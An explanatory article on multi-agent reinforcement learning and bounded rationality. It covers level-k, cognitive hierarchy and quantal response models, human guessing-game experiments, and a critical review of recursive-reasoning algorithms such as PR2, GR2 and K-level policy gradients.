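# Multi-agent reinforcement learning with bounded-rational opponents, and the risks when AI systems model each other

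## Games, learning agents and limited depth of reasoning

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents might be poker programs, driverless cars merging into one lane, or trading systems bidding for the same goods. Each agent's reward depends on what the others do, so each has a reason to predict the others. Whether one car should yield depends on whether the other will, which depends on what the other expects the first to do, and so on without end. Any real agent, human or artificial, stops reasoning at some depth, and its opponent may stop at a different one.

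In this field, an *opponent* is any other player, hostile or not, whose behaviour an agent has to predict. When the two share a goal, *partner* is the more natural word. An agent's *opponent model* is its prediction of what another agent will do and how that agent will learn.

### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learning agent finds itself in some state, picks an action, receives a number called the reward, and lands in a new state. The usual formal description is the Markov decision process, which has four parts, as Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, set them out: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function $R$. The agent's *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, is its rule for choosing: the probability of each action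 given what it has observed. A good policy is one with a high expected total reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Many agents store the policy in a neural network, whose adjustable numbers go by the single letter $\theta$. *Policy gradient* methods let the agent act for a while and then shift $\theta$ a small step in the direction that raises expected reward:

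$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The agent cannot compute the gradient exactly, so it estimates it from its own play. Actions become more probable if they preceded unusually high reward and less probable if they preceded unusually low reward. This requires no understanding of the environment, but the environment must stay stable long enough for past experience to remain useful.

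Other learners do not hold still. If an opponent picks action $b$ with probability $\pi_{\text{opp}}(b|s)$, then the reward our agent can expect from action $a$ is

$$r(s,a) = \sum_b \pi_{\text{opp}}(b|s)\, r(s,a,b),$$

and this changes whenever the opponent's policy does. Take rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, against an opponent that plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each. Paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round, so a policy gradient learner drifts towards paper. But the opponent is learning too, and drifts towards scissors. Once it plays scissors half the time and the others a quarter each, paper earns −0.25. The state and the action are the same as before, and what the learner learned about them is now false. It drifts towards rock, the opponent towards paper, and the two can go on chasing each other round the circle.

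Researchers call this the moving target problem, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that most results about single learners break down once several agents adapt at once. They sort the ways of coping with it into five categories, from crude to elaborate. An agent can *ignore* the problem and, as a *naive learner*, treat everyone else as a fixed part of the environment. It can *forget*, giving recent experience more weight than old. It can prepare responses to a few *target* opponents, or *learn* a model of the opponent from its play. Or it can use a *theory of mind* and treat the opponent as an agent that also models its opponents, which is the only approach of the five that raises the question of how many levels deep the reasoning should go.

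### Four small games

Much of what researchers know about agents that model each other comes from games whose payoffs fit in a small table. In a *zero-sum* game, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a *common-interest* game, all players receive the same payoff, so they only need to coordinate their choices, as when two drivers must pick the same side of the road. Nearly all other games are *mixed-motive*, meaning the players share some interests but not others.

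In the tables below the row player's payoff comes first. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| **Paper** | +1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a temptation to cheat. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection:

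| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt nobody gains by cheating, and the danger is doubt. Hunting stag pays best, but only if the other hunter turns up; hare is a smaller, certain meal:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 10, 10 | 0, 4 |
| **Hare** | 4, 0 | 4, 4 |

Chicken has two drivers heading straight for each other. Each would like the other to be the one who swerves, and a crash is far worse than losing face:

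| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

### Best responses, guarantees and exploitability

A *best response* is the policy that earns a player the most reward, given the other players' policies. If the other driver is certain to swerve, the best response is to go straight, and if the other driver is certain to go straight, it is to swerve. Players are in a *Nash equilibrium* when each player's policy is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

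The prisoner's dilemma, played once, has one equilibrium, mutual defection, which both players like less than mutual cooperation. The stag hunt has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, and the definition of equilibrium gives no basis for choosing between them. Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and a third in which both randomise. If the other driver goes straight with probability $q$, swerving earns $-q$ on average and going straight earns $(1-q) - 10q = 1 - 11q$. These are equal at $q = 0.1$, so in the third equilibrium each driver goes straight one time in ten, and they crash on average once in a hundred meetings. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium has both players choosing each move a third of the time.

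An agent that knows nothing about its opponent can still ask what it can secure against the worst one. This is the *guaranteed value*,

$$v = \max_{\pi} \min_{\sigma} u(\pi, \sigma),$$

where $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is the agent's expected payoff when it plays $\pi$ and the opponent plays $\sigma$. For rock-paper-scissors it is 0, for the prisoner's dilemma 1 (defect), for the stag hunt 4 (hunt hare) and for chicken −1 (swerve). In two-player zero-sum games the guaranteed value is also what each side earns in equilibrium, which is why "play the equilibrium" is such sound advice in poker. The stag hunt shows how little that advice carries over. A player who insists on the guarantee gets 4 every time, and a pair who trust each other get 10.

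*Exploitability* measures how far a policy falls below that guarantee when the opponent has adapted to it:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v - \min_{\sigma} u(\pi, \sigma).$$

Always playing rock has exploitability 1, since an opponent who notices will always play paper. The half-rock policy from the learning example has exploitability 0.25, and uniform play has 0. Exploiting another player usually makes an agent more exploitable itself. For example, the best response to the half-rock player is to always play paper, which earns 0.25 a round but has exploitability 1, the maximum.

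In larger games nobody can compute the minimum exactly, so researchers train an opponent against the frozen policy and measure how much the opponent wins. The result is a lower bound, because a better-trained opponent might win more.

### The number-guessing contest

Equilibrium requires each player to find a best response and to predict correctly what everyone else will do. *Bounded rationality* assumes less. A boundedly rational agent has limited information, computing power or time, so its choices fall short of the optimum. *Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning* (Wen, Yang and Wang, 2019) traces the concept to the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon.

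A simple guessing game shows bounded rationality clearly. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Two thirds of the average can't exceed 67, so no one should guess higher than that. If everyone realizes this, no one should guess above 45, and repeating the reasoning lowers the limit to 30 and then further. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. Economists often call the game the beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition in which entrants try to guess which faces the other entrants will find prettiest.

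In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play the guessing game for four rounds, with a prize of about $13 a round. In the first round of the two-thirds version, the average guess was 36.73, and nobody chose the equilibrium, 0. Guesses clustered around 33 and 22, the numbers a player reaches by starting at 50, the average of random guesses, and multiplying by two thirds once or twice. Across her versions of the game, only 6 to 10 percent of players went three steps or further. The best guess was about 25, so players who reasoned two steps ahead came close to it, and a player who chose the equilibrium would have lost.

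Nagel's sessions with a target of four thirds of the average show that people reasoned from 50, the average they would expect if everyone else guessed at random, rather than from 100, where the elimination argument starts. The elimination argument doesn't help players choose a guess in this version, because four thirds of 100 is off the scale. Yet the median first guess was 66, almost exactly four thirds of 50.

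The pattern has held up well. Three decades after Nagel, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, got an average of 36.56 from 72 students. Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999), in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, analysed larger, less controlled contests in three European newspapers and magazines, which drew about 7,900 entries. Readers had a week or more to think, and the averages were lower, at 18.91, 25.47 and 22.08. Entries again peaked at 33 and 22, with a third peak at the equilibrium. Readers who followed the logic to the end and sent in 0 or 1 still lost, because the winning numbers were 13, 16.99 and 14.7.

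Guesses vary a good deal with who is playing. In the samples collected in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004), company chief executives guessed 37.9 on average, students at the California Institute of Technology 23.0 and game theorists 19.1. Guesses also depend on who people think they are playing. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports that people guess lower against language models than against other people. A low guess can therefore come from someone who reasons deeply or from someone who merely believes the others do.

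Guesses fell steadily over Nagel's four rounds (in one group the median went from 33 to 29, 14 and 10), but the players were mostly not learning to think further ahead. Measured from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth stayed at two steps. The players had updated their starting point and then made the same short calculation. Nagel found that a simpler rule, in which players shift towards whatever would have worked better last time, fitted about 73 percent of the adjustments after a losing round. A group can therefore approach an equilibrium without anyone in it reasoning more deeply, and the same may be true of a population of learning agents.

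### Level-k

The level-k model turns this pattern into a definition. A level 0 player does not model others at all, and its action $a^{(0)}$ comes from outside the theory. A level 1 player best-responds to level 0, a level 2 player to level 1, and in general

$$a^{(k)} = \text{BR}\left(a^{(k-1)}\right) \quad \text{for } k \ge 1,$$

where BR stands for best response. In the guessing contest, with level 0 averaging 50, this gives 33.3, 22.2, 14.8, 9.9 and so on towards 0. (In a small group the exact best response is slightly lower, since a player's own guess moves the average.)

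The predictions of a level-k model depend on what it assumes about level 0. In rock-paper-scissors, if level 0 favours rock, then level 1 plays paper, level 2 scissors and level 3 rock. If level 0 favours paper instead, level 1 plays scissors, level 2 rock and level 3 paper. If level 0 picks uniformly at random, all three replies earn the same, so the model gives no prediction.

A second difficulty is that different levels can act alike. In the same example, levels 0 and 3 do, so they cannot be told apart by observing their behaviour. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gives a starker case, a bargaining game in which two agents each claim items from a shared pool and get nothing if their claims overlap. If level 0 claims some bundle, level 1's best response is to claim everything else. Level 2's best response is then to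 claim the original bundle, so levels 0 and 2 make identical demands. On any finite set of actions, the sequence of best responses must eventually repeat itself or settle on one action, and depth can be inferred from behaviour only up to that point.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, every level from 1 up defects, so choices alone can't distinguish these levels. The repeated game allows more strategies, but choices can still mislead. In *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) had 394 students choose whole strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of uncertain length and also asked what they expected others to choose. Two students might both pick "always defect", one because she expects others to pick strategies at random (level 1) and the other because she expects them to defect (level 2). Only their stated beliefs distinguish them. Using both beliefs and choices,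 Gill and Rosokha found a shift from level 1 towards level 2 as the students gained experience. This is the opposite of Nagel's result, but the two games are so different that both results may well be right.

The level-k assumption that everyone else reasons exactly one level below you looks less plausible as the levels rise. A level 4 player in the contest guesses 9.9 because they believe the whole room is guessing 14.8, which no room of ordinary people does. Camerer and colleagues point to a market-entry game where the assumption also fails. Players gain by entering a market only if not too many others do. Under level-k, successive levels make opposite decisions, so average entry jumps abruptly once demand passes one half, whereas real entry rises smoothly with demand.

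### The cognitive hierarchy

Camerer, Ho and Chong's own model repairs this by letting each player believe in a mixture of lower levels. Let $f(k)$ be the true share of players who think $k$ steps ahead. The model sets it by a Poisson distribution with a single parameter $\tau$, the average number of steps:

$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!}.$$

A player who thinks $k$ steps ahead knows the relative shares of everyone below, but does not imagine that anyone thinks as far or further. That player's belief about the share of $h$-step players is

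$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)} \quad \text{for } h < k,$$

and zero for $h \ge k$. The player then best-responds to this mixture.

Take $\tau = 1.5$, the value that Camerer and colleagues suggest for new games. One-step players see only level 0, so they guess 33.3, as before. Two-step players see levels 0 and 1 in the ratio 1 to 1.5, or 40 percent and 60 percent. They expect an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guess two thirds of that, 26.7. Carrying on in the same way:

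| Steps of thinking | Share of players | Guess under level-k | Guess under the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The average guess in this population is about 33.5, so the winning number is about 22.3. In the hierarchy, players who reason more deeply make guesses closer to this number, and further reasoning soon stops helping. Under level-k, their guesses would fall below it and keep falling.

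Estimates of $\tau$ vary considerably. Across 24 guessing-contest samples they have a median of 1.30 and a mean of 1.61, but individual samples range from 0 to 4.9, and raising the stakes from $1 to $4 roughly doubled the estimate in one game. Across 60 other games the median was 1.55. The estimates are regular enough to give a rough forecast of how a crowd will play, but they help very little in predicting a single unknown opponent.

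The model also fails in some games. In a contest with only two players, the lower number always wins, so anyone who thinks even one step should pick 0. At $\tau = 1.5$ that would be 78 percent of players, but in experiments far fewer do. Camerer and colleagues also report three matrix games where many people chose the equilibrium action although no number of thinking steps leads to it. The best fit for those games set $\tau$ to zero, which treats every player as choosing at random. They also describe the assumption that level-0 players pick uniformly as "a placeholder assumption".

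### Quantal response

Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy keep best responses and let beliefs be wrong. Quantal response does the reverse. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, let players make mistakes, with costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones, and assume that everyone allows correctly for everyone else's mistakes. In the usual version the probability of action $a$ is a softmax of expected payoffs:

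$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\lambda u(b)}}.$$

The precision $\lambda$ sets how noisy the player's choices are. At $\lambda = 0$ the player picks at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the choice approaches a best response. If one of two actions is better by one unit of payoff, a player with $\lambda = 0.2$ takes it 55 percent of the time and one with $\lambda = 2$ takes it 88 percent. Reinforcement learning agents often use the same formula to choose their actions, so it describes both human error and the behavior of many artificial agents.

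In a quantal response *equilibrium*, the expected payoffs in the formula depend on the opponents' noisy choices, which in turn depend on the player's own. The solution is a set of probabilities that reproduces itself. Chicken makes a good illustration. Going straight beats swerving by $1 - 10q$, so when both drivers have the same precision and behave alike, $q$ must satisfy

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(1 - 10q)}}.$$

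With $\lambda = 10$, each driver goes straight about 12 percent of the time, close to the 10 percent of exact equilibrium. With $\lambda = 1$, they go straight 22 percent of the time, and crashes are five times as frequent as in exact equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that, for the softmax version, the solutions approach Nash equilibria as the noise goes to zero.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that without further assumptions about the errors, the theory can fit any behaviour in any game of this kind, so no observed behaviour could refute it. For example, if one option pays 2 and another pays 1, and the worse option carries an error of +2 nine times in ten and −18 the tenth time, the error averages zero but the worse option looks better nine times in ten. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game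 Theory for Social Science*, reply that applied work rules this out by assuming that errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. The better of two options must then get at least half the choices. The reply seems right for the softmax formula, but $\lambda$ must still be fitted, and its meaning depends on the scale of the payoffs as well as on the player. If every payoff is multiplied by ten, the same $\lambda$ describes someone ten times as precise.

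The main flaw of quantal response equilibrium as a model of people is its assumption that players have correct beliefs about how others will play, which is demanding for people new to a game. The best evidence on this comes from a much larger experiment.

### How much rests on the assumed level 0 and the assumed noise

In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected 93,460 choices by 4,900 people in 2,416 different two-by-two games, with no feedback between games. They scored each theory on a scale where 0 percent is random guessing and 100 percent is the accuracy of a neural network trained on the same data. Nash equilibrium scored 22 percent, and a level 1 player with softmax noise and some risk aversion scored 82 percent. Letting a network adjust the depth of reasoning and noise for each game raised the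 score to 97 percent.

The main flaw in the older models was that their parameters were fixed across games. Fixing the noise seems to have been a bigger problem than fixing the depth of reasoning, since a version that kept everyone at level 2 and let only the noise vary by game already scored 96. This may not hold for richer games, because games with two actions per player leave little room for deep reasoning to show. In the fitted model, people's own choices had an average precision of 9.28, while the precision they expected of others was 1.09. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that people treat their opponents as far more erratic than they are themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the correct beliefs that quantal response equilibrium assumes.

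A wrong assumption about level 0 can be just as damaging. Wang and colleagues tested the assumption by pairing players and having each write a message to persuade their partner before the team decided. The messages showed where each player's reasoning began. In the guessing contest, the textbook assumption that level-0 picks average 50 held up reasonably well. Eleven of the 72 players (15 percent) were clearly level 0, and their picks averaged 49.82. The other players' assumptions about level-0 picks averaged 57.57, and only 13 of 35 named exactly 50.

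One experiment used a game with ten boxes in a row, containing the amounts 19, 18, 17 and so on down to 11, and then 20. A player receives the amount in the chosen box, plus a bonus of 20 if that box is immediately to the left of the opponent's. The textbook level 0 player simply takes the largest amount, 20. Level 1 should then take the adjacent 11, for a total of 31, level 2 the 12, and so on leftwards until level 9 reaches 19. Real players tend to choose the two end boxes, 19 and 20. Taken literally, the level-k model would classify many of them as level 9 reasoners, which is implausible.

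The first study of this game attributed the result to noise, meaning that players make errors, expect errors, and expect others to expect them. Wang and colleagues found another possible cause. Of the 31 players they classed as level 0, only 12 had picked 20, the textbook level 0 choice, and the rest had spread over the other boxes. Higher-level players' beliefs about level 0 matched neither the textbook nor what level 0 players actually did.

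The assumption about level 0 can change the level assigned to a player. If level 0 picks a box uniformly at random, every box except the last has a one-in-ten chance of the bonus, which adds 2 on average. Choosing 19 then earns an average of 21, compared with 20 for the 20 box and 13 for the 11 box, so a level 1 player takes 19. Because 19 is the first box, a level 2 player cannot choose a box to its left and takes 20. These are the two boxes people crowd into, and a player who picked 19 now counts as level 1 instead of level 9.

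## Training agents that reason a fixed number of steps ahead

The direct way to build a level-k player is to write down a level 0 policy, train a second policy against it by reinforcement learning until it comes close to a best response, freeze the result as level 1, and then train level 2 against that. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) builds a library of policies this way, each trained against one kind of limited opponent, for use against an adversary of unknown level.

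Recursive reasoning can also stabilize the joint training of a team of agents, a use that has little to do with limited opponents. When several agents train together, each one has to learn while the others are changing. An agent that first works out the others' updates can respond to the policies they are about to have. It doesn't have to guess how many steps ahead the others reason, because the training program has all of their parameters and can compute the updates directly.

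The formulas for the two uses look almost the same, and researchers often justify a method by the first use but then test the second. It therefore matters a lot who the other players were in the experiments for each method below.

### Predicting how an opponent will react

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an early method of this kind for deep reinforcement learning, PR2. Most earlier algorithms treated the players' actions as independent once the state was known. PR2 gives the agent a model $\rho(b|s,a)$ of how likely the opponent is to respond with action $b$ if the agent takes action $a$. The policy gradient then becomes

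$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) \sum_b \rho(b|s,a)\, Q(s,a,b)\right],$$

where $Q(s,a,b)$ is the total reward the agent can expect after the pair of actions $a$ and $b$ in state $s$. An action becomes more probable if it would pay well once the opponent had reacted to it. (When both sides move at once, the opponent can't literally react. The reaction stands in for how the opponent would adapt if the agent kept playing $a$.) In level-k terms the modelled opponent is at level 1 and the agent at level 2, although Wen and colleagues call this level-1 recursion.

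In one test of PR2, two agents each pick a number between −10 and 10 and receive the same reward. The reward surface has a broad hill at (−5, −5), where the reward is 0, and a narrow peak at (5, 5), where it is 10. The agents start near (0, 0), where the reward is about −4.4. If one agent moves to −5 alone, the reward rises to −2.2, and if one moves to 5 alone, it falls to −11.1. A learner that assumes its partner's behaviour is fixed therefore moves towards the lower hill. A PR2 agent assumes its partner will follow when it evaluates the move to 5, and pairs of PR2 agents found the peak. The other algorithms ended up on the lower hill, except for one that occasionally escaped.

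The weak spot is the source of $\rho$. PR2 does not fit it to records of what the opponent did. It derives the model from the agent's own $Q$:

$$\rho(b|s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a,b)}}{\sum_{b'} e^{Q(s,a,b')}}.$$

This is the quantal response formula with a precision of 1, but it uses the agent's payoffs instead of the opponent's, so the agent expects the opponent to favor actions that benefit the agent. That is reasonable when the two share a reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agent would expect the other player to cooperate 95 percent of the time if it cooperates and 98 percent of the time if it defects. It therefore defects, expecting a payoff of about 4.9, but gets 1 if the opponent also defects.

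*Recursive Reasoning Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Isele and colleagues, 2022) makes the same objection, that PR2 assumes the other agents share its reward. The results in competitive games only partly fit this objection. PR2 beat most of its rivals but lost to MADDPG, an algorithm with access to every agent's policy during training. PR2 did worst in a game where two agents must keep an adversary from learning which of two landmarks is their target. Wen and colleagues attribute this to MADDPG's extra information. It seems at least as likely that PR2 did badly because it modelled the adversary as cooperative, and the experiment can't distinguish these causes.

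### GR2: from a random player up to level k

Wen and colleagues then extended the idea to any number of levels, under the name generalized recursive reasoning, or GR2. Level 0 picks its action uniformly at random. Higher levels come from a chain of imagined replies that alternates between the two players. A level 2 agent imagines a random action of its own, then the opponent's reply to that action, and then plays its own reply to the reply. A level 3 agent starts one step earlier, with a random action by the opponent. In general,

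$$\pi_k(a_k|s) \propto \int \pi_k(a_k|s,b_{k-1}) \left[\int \rho_{k-1}(b_{k-1}|s,a_{k-2})\,\pi_{k-2}(a_{k-2}|s)\,da_{k-2}\right] db_{k-1}.$$

The inner integral gives the level $k-1$ opponent's reply to an imagined version of the agent at level $k-2$. The outer integral gives the agent's reply to that opponent. The program computes $\pi_{k-2}$ by applying the same formula again, and so on down to level 0.

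A second version, GR2-M, borrows the cognitive hierarchy's idea that opponents may be at any lower level, and gives the levels Poisson weights with a mean of 1.5. However, the formula as Wen and colleagues write it averages the agent's own actions at the different levels, which is not the same as best-responding to a mixture of opponents. For example, in the stag hunt that pays 10 for a joint stag and 4 for a hare, if half of all partners hunt stag, the best response is always to hunt stag, which earns 5 on average. Averaging the best replies to the two kinds of partner would mean hunting stag half the time, which earns 4.5 on average.

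Training uses the actor-critic scheme, in which a critic learns $Q$ and an actor, the policy, learns from the critic. Each round goes as follows:

1. The agents act with their level-k policies, and the program stores what happened.
2. The program draws a batch of stored moments, and each agent runs its chain of imagined replies for each of them.
3. The critic moves $Q(s,a,b)$ towards $r + \gamma V(s')$, the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, which it works out using the opponent model.
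4. The policy shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly, with a bonus for keeping some randomness.
5. The opponent model shifts towards the softmax of $Q$, as in PR2.

Computing the chain exactly would soon take too much computation, since every level adds another integral over all possible actions. Wen and colleagues simplify it in two ways. First, they assume each player inside the chain takes its average action, which reduces each integral to a single number. Only the action the agent actually plays is drawn at random. Second, they share the parameters of a player's networks across levels, so the levels differ only in their inputs. To make up for the lost detail, they add a training term that rewards the agent when its level $k$ action does better than its own level $k-2$ action against the imagined opponent at level $k-1$.

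### What the GR2 agents learned

The main test was the guessing contest, with a target of $p$ times the average. Agents received a reward based on their distance from the target, and each played against copies trained by the same method. They ended up guessing these numbers:

| Method | p = 0.7, 2 agents | p = 0.7, 10 agents | p = 1.1, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GR2, level 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
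| GR2, level 2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 94.2 |
| GR2, level 1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 92.2 |
| PR2 | 4.4 | 9.8 | 64.0 |
| DDPG with a theory-of-mind model | 7.1 | 13.2 | 63.1 |
| DDPG with a simple opponent model | 8.7 | 12.0 | 61.7 |
| Multi-agent soft Q-learning | 8.3 | 8.7 | 87.5 |
| MADDPG | 10.6 | 18.1 | 68.2 |
| DDPG, each agent learning alone | 18.6 | 30.2 | 52.2 |

GR2 did very well at finding the equilibrium compared with other methods of its day. But its level 1 agents guessed 0.3, while a level 1 player, who by definition responds to random guesses, would guess about 34 with ten players and $p = 0.7$. In GR2, the level describes how the program computes each update, and hundreds of updates carry the agent far past that depth of reasoning. The table therefore should not be read as a comparison of boundedly rational players. Closeness to the equilibrium would also be an odd measure for such a comparison,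 since the equilibrium guess of 0 would have lost in Nagel's experiments with people.

The stag hunt result has a simpler explanation, which is that the opponent model is optimistic by design. In Wen and colleagues' version, two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get 2 each. If only one player hunts stag, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. GR2, PR2 and the theory-of-mind method reached the full reward of 4, while the other methods got stuck at the worse equilibrium or somewhere in between. With these payoffs, the opponent model gives a 95 percent chance that the partner will hunt stag if the agent does, which makes stag worth about 3.9 and hare about 2.7. When both players use this model, both hunt stag and the prediction comes true. The formula doesn't depend on what the partner actually does, so an agent whose partner always hunted hare would presumably keep hunting stag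 and earn 1 instead of 2.

### Learning each player's own best reply

The Recursive Reasoning Graph of Ma and colleagues removes the assumption of a shared reward by training all agents centrally. Each agent has an extra network, called a central actor, that learns the agent's best reply to any actions of the others, as measured by the agent's own reward. Level 0 is each agent's current policy instead of a random player. The central actors pass their replies to one another, with one round of messages per level, and each agent's real policy then trains against these replies.

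In a zero-sum game where one player earns the product of the two players' numbers and the other loses it, the graph agents settled on the equilibrium at (0, 0), while several standard methods swung between extremes and PR2 wandered. The graph agents also outperformed most other methods at pushing opponents off a platform in simulated robot sumo. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that when two outcomes are equally good, the agents may fail to coordinate, because each picks a different one and expects the other to follow.

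### One update, recomputed against everyone else's

K-level policy gradients take the second use of recursion to its logical end and drop the opponent model altogether. Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from the parameters $\theta_i$ of every agent $i$ and compute

$$\theta_i^{(k)} = \theta_i + \eta_i \nabla_{\theta_i} J_i\left(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}^{(k-1)}\right), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K,$$

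where $\theta_{-i}$ stands for the parameters of all the other agents, $\eta_i$ is the step size and $\theta^{(0)}$ is the starting point. At $k=1$ this is ordinary policy gradient learning. At $k=2$ each agent throws away its first step, goes back to where it began, and steps again, this time against the policies the others would have after their first step. However large $K$ is, every agent ends up one gradient step from its starting point, in a better-chosen direction.

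A small calculation shows why this helps. Both PR2 and GR2 faced a two-by-two game in which the only equilibrium has each player choosing evenly between its two actions, and in which ordinary learners circle round that point. Let $x$ and $y$ be the players' distances from it. In this game the first player's gradient is $-2y$ and the second's is $2x$. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary updates give

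$$x' = x - 0.2y, \qquad y' = y + 0.2x,$$

and the distance from the equilibrium grows by 2 percent every time. At $k=2$ the first player replaces $y$ by $y + 0.2x$, and the second replaces $x$ by $x - 0.2y$:

$$x' = 0.96x - 0.2y, \qquad y' = 0.96y + 0.2x.$$

Now the distance shrinks by about 2 percent per update, and the players spiral in. The rate stays at about 2 percent for $k=3$ and above, so in this game nearly all the benefit comes from one round of anticipation. Wen and colleagues used a similar argument to prove that GR2 learning converges in two-player games like this one. However, their proof assumes each player has the other's true gradient, which the opponent model in their algorithm does not supply.

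The recursion in $k$ could itself run wild, with each correction larger than the last. Reddi and colleagues prove that it settles if the largest step size satisfies

$$\eta < \frac{1}{L(n-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $L$ measures how sharply one agent's gradient can change when the others' parameters change. Each further level then alters the update by at most a fraction $\eta L(n-1)$ of the bound on the previous change. The safe step size falls as the team grows, to $1/(26L)$ for a team of 27. This condition concerns the recursion inside a single update. For learning as a whole to approach a local Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by a small change of policy, the proof also needs the agents to start near it and puts further conditions on the step sizes.

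Their illustration has two points on a plane, at (0, 0) and (3, 2), that want to meet. Each takes a step of length 1, and scores best if its step points at the place where the other one lands. The right answer is to walk straight at each other, which for the first point means an angle of 33.7 degrees. Suppose that at first one plans to go due east and the other due west. If each simply aimed at the other's planned landing place, the first would turn to 45 degrees, too far. Aiming instead at where the other would land after making that same correction gives 29.4 degrees, and the next two rounds give 35.3 and 33.1. (The real algorithm takes a small gradient step towards each aim, but the errors shrink in the same way.)

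In larger games nobody can compute these gradients exactly, and playing fresh games at every level would be slow, so Reddi and colleagues reuse the experience the team has already collected. One version of the method weights each recorded moment according to how probable the teammates' recorded actions are under their updated policies. Another draws new actions from the updated policies and gets their value from the critic.

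The researchers tested the method at $k=2$ on battles from the video game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit, and on simulated robots, where each agent controls some of the joints. When added to the team-learning algorithm MAPPO, the method matched or beat every competing method on 9 of 11 maps in one version of the StarCraft test. In another version, when added to a different algorithm, FACMAC, it matched or beat every competing method on 8 maps. On two notoriously hard maps, it was the only method to win more than 5 percent of battles. Averaged over tasks, it improved on plain FACMAC by 98 percent in StarCraft and 114 percent on the robots.

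Reddi and colleagues note that those averages are inflated by tasks that plain FACMAC never really solved. In the FACMAC comparison, the new method also used a different optimiser (the routine that turns gradients into parameter changes) from the other methods, so the recursion may not explain the whole difference. In the MAPPO comparison, both methods used the same optimiser, and the one with recursion still did better. Training took 28 percent longer at $k=2$ and 106 percent longer at $k=5$, for small further gains in most cases.

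### Who the other players were

The StarCraft and robot experiments test only the second use of recursion. All the learning agents are teammates with a common reward, the enemy army follows built-in rules, and the program has access to every teammate's exact update. After training, each agent acts using an ordinary policy network, without recursion. Reddi and colleagues leave competitive games to future work. Their results are good evidence that anticipating known updates makes teams learn better, but they provide no evidence about how well an agent can predict an unfamiliar one.

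GR2 and PR2 are motivated by limited opponents, yet most of their experiments pair an agent with others trained by the same method. In one exception, Wen and colleagues had GR2 and ten other methods play a navigation game in which two agents should reach landmarks without colliding, first in self-play and then paired one to one with the other methods. GR2 did best in both settings, but every method did worse with unfamiliar partners, which Wen and colleagues attribute to opponent models being more accurate in self-play. PR2 also did worse with unfamiliar partners in the game with the hill and the peak. Wen and colleagues report that it reached only the low hill when paired with MADDPG or the simple opponent-modelling method, and didn't settle on either the hill or the peak with the other two partners.

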